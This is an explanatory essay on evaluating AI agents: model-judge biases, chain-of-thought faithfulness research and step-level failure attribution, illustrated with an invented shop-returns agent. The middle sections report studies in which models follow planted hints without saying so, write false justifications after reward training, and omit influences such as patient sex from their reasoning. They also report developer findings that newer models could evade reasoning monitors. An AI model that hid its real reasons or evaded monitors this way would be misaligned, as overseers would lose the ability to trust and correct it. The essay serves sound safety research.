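When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect its choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this position bias can reach 10 to 15 percentage points. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that the bias varies substantially between judges and datasets, so a team should measure it on its own material. The shop avoids the problem by having its judge answer a question about one trace at a time.

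Judges also tend to favour longer answers, and their ratings follow length more closely than people's do. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had judges and people rate how verbose a set of responses was. The judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with actual length, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings (1 would be a perfect match).

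Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, is harder to measure because a model's answers may really be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the rank the same answer gets from other judges. A good answer should rank highly with all of them, so only the difference counts as bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) applies the same caution to judges that favour models from their own family. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge whether a text is its own or another model's can bias its verdict in either direction. The shop should remove the agent's model name from traces before judging them, and preferably choose a judge from a different developer.

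*BabelJudge* (2026) also cites evidence that judges become much less reliable in languages with little training text, so rates the shop measured on English conversations may not hold for customers who write in other languages. The paper tests judges by damaging a good answer in a known way and checking whether they prefer the original. This requires no human labels, but planted defects may be easier to spot than real ones.

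### Using one opaque model to check another

A team that can't explain why its agent refused a return may not be able to explain its judge's verdicts either. Advocates of automated review can answer that it doesn't need to if it knows how often the judge is wrong. Doctors can use a screening test without understanding all of its chemistry if they know how often it misses a disease and how often it raises a false alarm. The study of product recommendations defends its judge similarly. It uses human labels to measure how often the judge errs, and it doesn't replace those labels with the judge's verdicts.

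This defence works better for overall rates than for single verdicts. In that study the judge made 24 errors, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other. Because these partly cancelled out, the estimated rate was off by only four percentage points. A manager could use that estimate, but a customer whose case was judged wrongly would not benefit from the errors cancelling out.

Adding more judges doesn't remove the need for human labels. Pilditch and colleagues say that agreement between judges, or between repeated runs of one judge, doesn't show that a label is correct. The judges in the psychometric study shared a bias. Their ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same responses didn't. A panel of such judges could agree with one another and with the model, and all be wrong. METR had a related worry when GPT-5.6 Sol adopted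 the viewpoint of the agents whose traces it was reviewing.

Judges also give people more to check, because they produce explanations that may sound more certain than they should. Pilditch and colleagues' software, Transect, addresses this by linking each label to the part of the trace it describes and recording which judge assigned it. When the shop's judge flags a trace, the head of returns can then open the customer's request for a bigger size and the refund that followed, and decide for himself rather than trust the judge's explanation.

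## Does the written reasoning name what moved the answer?

When a model judge reports that a customer asked for an exchange, the head of returns can check the customer's message. He can't check an agent's stated reason for a refusal the same way, because the trace shows what the agent received but not which parts affected the answer. Researchers address this problem by planting an influence themselves. If they know it changed the answer, they can see whether the written reasoning mentions it.

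### Planting a hint

The planted-hint test has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 200 of 1,000 questions, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, or 25%. Some of the switches could be due to random sampling. If the model would have switched to the same option on 40 questions without the hint, the hint caused only about 160 switches, and the corrected rate is 50 out of 160, or 31%.

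An early version of the test appeared in Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), features of the prompt such as the order of the answer choices and people's demographics steered the models' answers, but the models didn't mention these features.

In a 2025 Anthropic study, Chen, Benton and colleagues ran the test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models that write out their reasoning before answering. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Others were more worrying, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and giving it the answer. Averaged over all types of hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the group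 of hints that included the unauthorised access message, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

Reasoning that left out the hint was substantially longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief. They also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models by rewarding them for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, the models often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer, which could make a reader more confident in that answer.

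### Hints that take work to follow

Supporters of written reasoning reply that these hints were too easy. Emmons and colleagues argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model can copy a hinted answer in a single forward pass and write a justification afterwards, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. It would need to write about the hint only if using it took more computation than the model can do between tokens. Anthropic accepts that its tasks weren't hard enough to require written reasoning, and that a model might be unable to leave out its real reasons on harder ones.

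The lower mention rate on harder questions doesn't refute this reply, because a hinted answer is as easy to copy on a hard question as on an easy one.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) describe in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* how Emmons and colleagues tested their claim by giving Google's Gemini models graduate-level science questions in three versions: one with no hint, one with a simple hint that stated a wrong answer in data attached to the question, and one with a complex hint that required the model to calculate the wrong answer from a rule. The models often followed the simple hint and frequently didn't mention it. With the complex hint, they chose the planted answer only about as often as with no hint, and when they did follow the hint, their reasoning often revealed it.

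Dhoot and colleagues repeated the test on 11 models from six families. One type of complex hint gave the answer as a sum of letters, such as (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, and dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which means option C. Each model got 60 questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, to reduce the chance that it would follow a hint because it couldn't answer the question.

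The researchers measured how often each model followed a hint without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, GPT-5.5's difference fell to 5 points. The largest difference was 17 points, for Qwen3.5-122B, although that model received a different type of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but its reasoning almost always showed the calculation.

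These results support Emmons and colleagues less directly than they may seem to, because most of the models rarely followed a complex hint. That leaves few cases for checking whether the written reasoning mentioned a hint the model had followed. Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether the models were unable to work out the hints or were less inclined to use them once they had to reason explicitly. Nearly every model could work out the hints in writing when that was the task, so inability seems less likely.

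Whether a hint requires written reasoning also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues compared how accurately models worked out the hints with and without written reasoning. On products such as 4,657 × 3,286 mod 4, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 44 to 56 percentage points when it had to answer at once, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell by at most 12. These problems are easier than they look, because only the last two digits of each number affect the remainder. A team can't assume that a task that forces one model to write out its steps will force another to do so.

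The models usually wrote out their calculations even when they didn't need to. Each model followed each type of complex hint without showing this in its reasoning at most 30% of the time. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training encourages models to write out their calculations, and caution that this habit could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor that reads their reasoning.

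Training can also make a model less likely to mention a simple hint that it followed. Dhoot and colleagues tested checkpoints from successive stages of training OLMo 3, an open model. After training on sample answers, the model failed to mention the hint in 43% of the cases where it followed one, corrected for chance. After subsequent training on preferences, the figure rose to 57%. The earlier version wrote sentences like "Given that the answer is B according to the metadata, I'll go with B". The later one tended to construct a derivation that ended at the hinted answer and present it as its own. The pattern may not hold for other models.

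### When the answer did need the reasoning

Google DeepMind's alignment team repeated the claim in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that written reasoning should be informative when a model needs it to get the right answer. In October, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested such cases in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* and found that the reasoning could still leave out an important influence on the answer.

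They point out that a model may need written reasoning to reach an answer even if a particular influence on that answer can take effect without being written down. For example, a model might have to write out its steps to interpret a patient's laboratory results, while the patient's age affects the diagnosis without appearing in any of those steps.

An invented case from the shop shows how they measure this. Suppose the agent also decides whether returned shoes are too worn for a refund, and some customers' records contain the note "has complained before". The agent refuses 60% of the returns with this note. When the engineer deletes the note and changes nothing else, it refuses 45%. Call these rates p11 and p01. The first digit shows whether the note is present, and the second shows that the model reasons in writing. The influence fraction is

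R = max(0, p11 − p01) / p11 = (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.60 = 0.25

Out of 100 runs with the note, 60 end in a refusal. About 45 refusals would have happened without it, so the note must have contributed to at least 15 of the 60. If the written reasoning reported this influence whenever it occurred, it would do so in at least 25% of the refusals. Suppose it does so in only 5%. The score is then

min(1, mention rate / R) = min(1, 0.05 / 0.25) = 0.20

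A score of 0.20 means that the influence appears in the written reasoning only a fifth as often as it must have occurred. The score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues. Bürger and colleagues extended the score to cases where the answer requires written reasoning.

R is a minimum because the note may also have contributed to refusals that would have happened anyway. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model that relies on one laboratory value for every diagnosis and is always right. Without that value, it still gets half the cases right from other evidence, so R is 50% even though the value influenced every diagnosis.

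To find answers that required written reasoning, the researchers made the model answer immediately and kept only the cases in which the probability of the target answer was below 1%. They also required the influence to raise the rate of that answer by more than 8 percentage points. They drew 1,000 responses to select the cases and another 1,000 to calculate the scores. Using the same responses for both would have favoured cases in which chance had exaggerated the influence, which would have made the scores too low.

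### What the medical tests found

In the main medical test, Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 pieces of information about each patient. The researchers removed the sentence containing one piece of information and measured how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis. In the cases that met their conditions, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and the clinical field "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence, so both scores were close to zero.

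In a second medical test, with 48 possible illnesses, the scores for age and sex were also well below 1. Two other apparent failures were not statistically significant, one for a family history of anaemia and one for the host city when the model had to guess Olympic athletes' sports.

A model judge labelled whether the reasoning actively used each piece of information, because models often restate all the patient's details at the start and then ignore some of them. The judge's labels matched human labels between 93% and 95% of the time. For each failure, the researchers also checked ten responses that the judge had labelled as not using the information, and they agreed with every label.

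The patient's sex might still have had its effect after the model had done the reasoning it needed. To test this, the researchers took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and cut it off where the model's preferred answer stopped changing. They then added the sex to the prompt, kept the reasoning and its activations fixed, and had the model answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex, and about 14% in the same test of the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore came through the reasoning, but the model hardly ever reported it there.

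Bürger and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The patient's sex may slightly bias many steps. The model may use it without saying so, for example by applying different normal ranges for men and women. Or the model may reason about it internally while writing about something else. The second explanation could be harmless, and these were all correct diagnoses, so the results don't show that the model discriminated against anyone. But an auditor looking for discrimination wouldn't be able to tell from the text that sex had played any part.

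The other models were Qwen3-4B, Gemma-4-E4B and Gemma-4-31B, and all had some failures. The largest has only 31 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The researchers didn't test larger models partly because the experiments already took about 5,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. More capable models may report such influences more often.

### Why the method can't judge a single response

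If one of the customers with a note in her record asks whether it caused her refusal, the engineer can tell her that the note contributed to at least 15 of every 60 refusals, but not whether hers was one of them.

She could delete the note and rerun the request, but a different answer might be due to sampling. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this, because removing a sentence can change a single token and thereby change the rest of the reasoning, even if the sentence had no real bearing on the decision. Bürger and colleagues add that two runs with identical reasoning could give different results in this test, with only one changing its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) likewise warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence that an explanation is faithful.

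The method also can't show that something had no influence. Deleting the note might leave the overall refusal rate unchanged because the note makes refusal more likely in some cases and less likely in others. A model could also get a perfect but uninformative score by citing every item in the customer's record as a reason. To detect this, the engineer would need a separate test with information she knows to be irrelevant.

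### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Written explanations can be useful even if they leave something out. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict its answers to similar questions. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease mainly because of the patient's age, a reader should be better able to predict its diagnosis for a younger patient with the same symptoms.

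They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, which covered medicine, business and moral dilemmas. Five other models tried to predict each answer, once with the first model's explanation and once without it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

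If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of the 30 points it could have risen. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. Using the written reasoning instead of the explanation given to the user led to the same conclusion.

A model's knowledge of itself accounts for only part of these gains, since another model's plausible explanation provided around nine-tenths of them. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is consistent evidence that they contain something an outsider couldn't infer.

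Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved, again choosing the option that killed the men.

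The gain also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diagnosing diabetes. These figures are averages, which Mayne and colleagues caution may not be good enough for safety-critical uses, where the worst cases matter.

Their results are compatible with those of Bürger and colleagues. An explanation that gives the three main reasons for a diagnosis will help predict the diagnosis in most similar cases, even if it omits a fourth reason. An engineer can therefore use it to understand how a model usually behaves, but someone who needs to know whether sex influenced the answer may not be able to find out from it.

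Mayne and colleagues also criticise planted-hint tests. They expect models to stop falling for hints as they improve, and if a hint doesn't change a model's answer, the test can't measure whether the written reasoning mentions the hint's influence. Models haven't fully stopped yet, since all 11 that Dhoot and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, still followed simple hints more often than chance would explain.

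### What developers report about current models

The evidence from developers is mixed and hard to compare. OpenAI found that monitors that read both a model's reasoning and its actions predict GPT-6 Astra's behaviour clearly less well than GPT-5.6 Sol's (reported in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). The decline appears at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning alone probably doesn't explain it.

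In its safety overview, OpenAI adds that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. These findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and in its tests overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The findings are therefore more relevant to catching deliberate evasion than to whether Astra's reasoning would mention a stale policy. But Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI also found signs that Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios.

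Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its past models but still informative. It saw no sign that the model obscured its reasoning unprompted. According to Davies and Bearman, the company's safety reports don't systematically include tests of faithfulness. Readable, useful reasoning could still leave out an influence on the answer, like those in the medical tests.

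Anthropic's recent system cards (the reports that accompany its models) include scores for unfaithful thinking from an automated audit. Davies and Bearman report that unfaithful thinking appears consistently, although the scores improve in more powerful models. Even if that trend is real, it can't be compared with OpenAI's results, because the companies define and measure faithfulness differently. Most of their tests are private, so outsiders can't easily repeat them. Some of the newest models also have more control over the text of their reasoning than earlier ones did.

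### Which result would settle the dispute

The two sides have mostly tested different kinds of task. Bürger and colleagues distinguish four, according to what requires written reasoning. The shop's examples here are invented:

| What requires written reasoning | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly nothing | The agent copies a decision suggested in the customer's record | Frequent omissions, including in large models |
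| The answer | The agent works out a complicated deadline, then a surname tips the decision | Omissions in small models |
| The answer and the effect of the influence on it | A surname slightly biases many steps of a long assessment | Omissions of two attributes in a thyroid test |
| An influence that takes many consecutive steps to process | The agent calculates a deadline from an exchange date | Few omissions, mostly in tests with planted clues |

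Bürger and colleagues think that Emmons and colleagues very probably tested the last kind. They expect written reasoning to become a reliable guide in such cases, provided the influence takes enough consecutive steps and nobody has trained the model to hide it. If so, both sets of results can be right.

The decisive experiment would test this expectation on a large current model whose raw reasoning is available. Researchers would choose influences that occur naturally in a task and vary how many consecutive steps the model needs to process them. They would confirm that the model can't complete those steps without writing them out, then calculate the score for each number of steps. They would also add irrelevant information to detect a model that lists everything as a reason.

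If the score rose to nearly 1 across models and subjects as the number of steps increased, supporters of written reasoning would be right about tasks of this kind. Their main argument would fail if the score stayed well below 1, because the model would be doing the necessary work while its written reasoning described something else.

The evidence so far supports the experimentalists on influences that take little or no reasoning, such as a surname or a suggested answer. If the reasoning doesn't mention a surname, that isn't evidence that the surname played no part. Better scores for such influences on large models could change this conclusion, but for now the engineer would have to vary the surname and compare the refusal rates. She has good reason to read the calculation first when a deadline takes several steps to work out.

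She would have to reconsider this whenever the shop changed its model. OpenAI found that Astra can complete many more tasks without written reasoning, so it may not need to write down a calculation that an older model had to.

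## Can the step that caused a failure be found?

Researchers use the term failure attribution for the task of finding which agent and which step caused a run to fail. An engineer can still try this when she can't trust the written reasoning to explain the failure. She can check every step of a five-step refusal herself, but for a run of 200 steps she would want a language model to read the trace and name the step.

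### Step 3 or step 4

Most later work uses the definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step t, replace it with a correct action, keep everything before it and let the later steps adapt. The mistake is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at step t) = 0

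If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the decisive error.

In the refused return, the agent retrieved last year's policy in step 3 and compared 40 days with its 30-day limit in step 4. If it had retrieved the current policy in step 3, it would have compared 40 days with the 60-day limit and approved the return. It would also have approved the return if it had noticed in step 4 that the policy was out of date and searched again. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure, so under the definition the earlier one, step 3, caused it.

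An annotator could still argue for step 4. Searching for "return policy" was sensible, and the search tool supplied the wrong file. If the result showed the policy's date, the agent's own first mistake was to ignore it.

Published labelling rules would also give different answers. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) chooses the earliest step that introduces a decisive error that is never repaired, which points to step 3. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prefers the first step at which the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but didn't, which would be step 4 if the date was visible. *AgentRx* (2026) looks for the first unrecoverable failure, which could be step 5 because the agent could have searched again until it sent the refusal.

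The answer also depends on what counts as a correct action. Replacing the refusal in step 5 with an approval would fix the run's outcome, and so would having the agent write in step 1, before any search, that the limit is 60 days. A useful test has to restrict corrections to what the agent could have known and done at that step.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues published their definition with a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, which were trying to answer real-world questions from two tests of AI assistants. In 126 runs, an algorithm had assembled a team of agents for the question. The other 58 runs, which are much longer, come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system in which an orchestrator directs four specialists, including one that browses the web.

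Three experts divided the runs among themselves and labelled the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed those cases until all three agreed, then checked samples of one another's work for consistency. The labelling took about 84 hours. The experts judged from the trace whether a correction would have made the run succeed, and did not rerun the systems to check.

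This procedure doesn't show how often experts working alone would choose the same step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which describes a similar benchmark, reports agreement among its three annotators before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 for the choice of agent and 0.64 for the choice of step.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a model find the labelled step:

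- **Whole trace at once.** The model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

These are the original results for GPT-4o when it also received the correct answer to the question:

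| Method | Right agent, short traces | Right agent, long traces | Right step, short traces | Right step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole trace at once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole trace at once worked best for identifying the agent that caused the failure, presumably because the model could compare what all the agents had done. It worked worst for identifying the step, and on short traces it did worse than guessing. Going through the trace step by step found more of the labelled steps but used about five times as many tokens. On the longest traces, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the labelled steps.

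The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. On the Magentic-One traces, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failures.

### Scores in October 2026

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark. The short traces average 9 steps and the long ones average 29.

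| Model | Right agent, short | Right agent, long | Right step, short | Right step, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 67.9% | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 57.1% | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 82.1% | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 67.9% | 42.9% | 28.6% |

Zheng and colleagues don't state how many traces they used, but every percentage fits a test set of 63 short traces and 28 long ones, about half of each group. The best scores for naming the step would then be 33 out of 63 for short traces and 11 out of 28 for long ones. With so few traces, the true rate could plausibly be about 40% to 64% for short traces and about 24% to 58% for long ones.

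The test therefore can't rank these models. Claude Opus 4.8 leads Claude Opus 5 by one trace on long traces, and GPT-5.6 Terra leads by one on short traces. The best two scores also can't establish how much harder long traces are, although all five models did worse on them. The improvement over GPT-4o is unlikely to be luck, since GPT-4o found at most 12.3% of the labelled steps on long traces, even when Zhang and colleagues combined two of their methods. Some of the improvement could come from models having seen the labels, which have been public since 2025.

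Naming the right agent is easier than finding the step, and the best score on long traces was 23 out of 28. But Magentic-One has only five agents, and a judge that names the web-browsing agent by default will often be right. Naming the agent also helps the engineer less, because the shop has only one.

### Dependencies, reruns and rules

A judge can easily mistake a later consequence for the cause of a failure, because the steps after an early error can look worse than the error itself. They contain failed tool calls and repeated attempts to recover. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this downstream contamination. In one of its examples, a wrong click at step 12 opens an irrelevant page, and the agents spend the following steps trying to get back on track.

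One remedy is to trace which steps depended on which. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, built a tool that maps where each step got its information. It marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements, follows their effects through the run, and has a model choose the one that caused the failure. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent used the table to compare two rankings but missed the film *Demon Slayer*, so step 19 reported five shared films instead of six. Because the tool links these steps, the model can trace the error to step 16 and rule out the table, which was correct.

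With GLM-5.2, this method found the labelled step in 52.7% of 184 runs. The best of seven other methods reached 43.5% with the same model, and reading the whole trace at once reached 17.9%. But better judge models may achieve much of this gain without this method. With a simple prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra found 47% of the steps (43 of 91, assuming the test sets had 63 and 28 traces).

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also traces dependencies, but first has a model describe how the task should go, without showing it the run's intermediate steps. This helps catch an early mistake when the later steps are consistent with it. A judge that reads only the refused return will confirm that 40 is more than 30. It has a reason to check the policy's date if it starts from a description that says the agent should find the policy now in force.

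A second approach is to rerun the system with corrections. In *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model suggests a small correction to the first step of a failed run, without revealing the solution, and the system continues from there. If it still fails, the method moves on to the next step. The first step whose correction leads to success is labelled the decisive error. The researchers also damaged single steps in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. They used over 2,000 runs labelled in these two ways to train a small model to identify the decisive step from a trace, without rerunning the system. They report that it outperformed much larger commercial models by up to 18.18% on Who&When.

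The published procedure tries each correction only once, so it can label the wrong step by chance. Suppose a failed run would succeed one time in five if someone ran it again. Every useless correction then has a one-in-five chance of appearing to work. Even if the first five steps contain no mistake, the search has a 67% chance of stopping at one of them (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

AgentRx takes a third approach and checks each step against rules. A model generates the rules from the tools' specifications, the applicable policies and the trace. The software logs every violation with its evidence, and a judge uses this log to choose the critical step. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, AgentRx found the labelled step in 36% to 40% of the Who&When runs, depending on the model, while the same models found it in 15% to 18% when they read the whole trace at once. For the shop, a rule that the agent may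 cite only the policy in force would flag the stale document immediately, but a rule that the search must return a file would not.

### What small models' activations contain

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether models that name the wrong step nevertheless have information about the right one. They had seven open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, read the traces and recorded the activations at the last token of each step. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that gives each step a score:

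s = w · x + b

Here x is the step's activations, rescaled to a common range. Training adjusts w and b so that labelled failure steps score higher than others. For a new trace, the probe picks the highest-scoring step.

The probes did better than the models' own answers in every case. On short traces, they found 37% to 48% of the labelled steps, compared with 11% to 24% for each model's best prompt. On long traces, they found 18% to 29%, compared with 4% to 18%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about these steps than their answers show.

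They then tried to get this information into the answers. They looked for attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that tended to focus on the failing step, and others that strongly influenced the answer. They fed the first group's selection into the second, a method they call grafting. This raised Qwen 7B's score on short traces to 30%, compared with 14% using its best prompt, which makes it more plausible that a model can use the information.

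The comparison between probes and prompts is uneven, though, because only the probes were trained on labelled Who&When traces. Activations can reflect a step's position, so a probe could learn that labels tend to fall in a certain part of a run. Zheng and colleagues report no test of a classifier given only a step's position. They also trained probes at two places in every layer and don't explain how they chose which one to report. If they chose the one that did best on the test traces, luck would have raised the scores.

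Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues provide some independent support. Their method looks for unusual activations in failed runs, without training on step labels, and passes evidence from later steps back to the earlier steps they drew on. With a 9-billion-parameter model, it found 48% of the labelled steps on short traces and 34% on long ones. However, they used labels from separate runs to choose the method's settings. Its scoring also favours earlier steps, so it would be useful to compare this method, too, with one that uses only a step's position.

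These results don't show that a larger model represents a better answer than the one it gives. The best closed models' answers already beat the best probe, by 52% to 48% on short traces and 39% to 29% on long ones. The gap between probe and answer might shrink as models get better at using what they represent, or it might remain while both become more accurate. Finding out would require probes on large models. If the shop runs a small open model, it could train a probe on its own labelled failures, but a team that rents a strong model would do better to ask it directly.

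### Does a failure have one decisive step?

All these scores compare a prediction with a label, which is usually a single step. In the original definition, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a run can contain several decisive errors and choose the earliest by convention.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts agree on which steps contribute to a failure. Three experts independently examined every step of 289 runs and marked the steps they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Some disagreements arose because the experts had different ideas about how to solve the task. For example, if the agents started by writing code, an expert who expected them to search the web first would fault that step, while an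 expert who found it acceptable to start with code would not.

The experts' disagreement is strong evidence against treating one person's label as the only right answer, but it doesn't show that most failures have several causes. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which makes disagreement more likely than asking for the earliest decisive error. Some of the marks may be mistakes, and nobody reran the systems to see which corrections worked.

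In and colleagues also argue that models seemed bad at this task only because earlier benchmarks accepted a single answer. Their test gives partial credit for ranking steps in roughly the same order as the experts. It is a reasonable measure for a team deciding what to inspect first, but a model that scores well on it may still often fail to name the exact step.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model read 95 failed runs, 88 of them from the Who&When benchmark, and look for the earliest fault whose effects reached the failure. In the 88 benchmark runs, the model chose the step labelled as decisive 40 times, an earlier step 37 times and a later one 11 times. The earlier step was often a wrong assumption in a plan, which the labelled step then acted on. In 34 of the 95 runs, the model also found a second, independent fault that contributed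 to the failure. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with independent human annotators, so these counts are suggestive at best.

The other finding comes from a text search rather than a model's judgement. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the system crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Who&When labels an agent other than the orchestrator as responsible for the failure in 21 of those 25.

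The labelled agent may well have made a mistake in these runs. But if the filter would have stopped the run anyway, correcting that mistake wouldn't have led to success, so it wasn't decisive under the benchmark's own definition. The long traces in Zheng and colleagues' test come from the same group, and if they are typical of it, about a dozen of the 28 ended this way.

Rafi and colleagues allow for joint causes. They define the decisive set as the smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough to produce the right outcome, leaving out steps that only pass information on. Suppose a customer returns shoes and a coat, and the agent misreads the date of one order and applies the wrong rule to the other. Correcting only one of these steps still leaves a wrong decision, so the decisive set contains both. But their tests focus on single steps, partly because the benchmark labels a single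 step in each run.

### Labels confirmed by replay

Adding annotators can show how much people disagree about the cause of a failure, but not who is right. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a failure on something earlier in the run should support the claim by changing that earlier part and continuing the run, or by using a method that others have validated in this way.

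The engineer's earlier experiment did this for step 3, when she replaced last year's policy with the current one. She can put a correction at step 4 through the same test (the figures are invented):

| Correction | Approvals in 20 reruns |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Step 3: supply the current policy | 19 |
| Step 4: make the agent check the policy's date | 16 |

Both corrections work, so the label "step 3" would hide one of them. The engineer can delete the old file and also instruct the agent to check dates, which would protect the shop the next time someone forgets to remove an old policy.

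Researchers could do the same for a random sample of real failures. They would write the smallest reasonable correction for each step that any annotator had marked, without looking at the final answer, and rerun each version about 20 times. With five marked steps and an unedited control, that makes 120 reruns per failure. Testing all ten pairs of steps as well would add 200. If one correction usually led to a correct answer and the others didn't, a single label would be enough. If several corrections worked separately, benchmarks should accept any of those steps, and if corrections worked only in pairs, benchmarks should label sets of steps.

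The reruns also have to start from the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times and continued with a fixed script instead of a model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the random number sequence used to determine which calls failed. Saving that position as well removed every difference. The final scores were the same throughout, so a team that checked only the outcome would have missed the problem.

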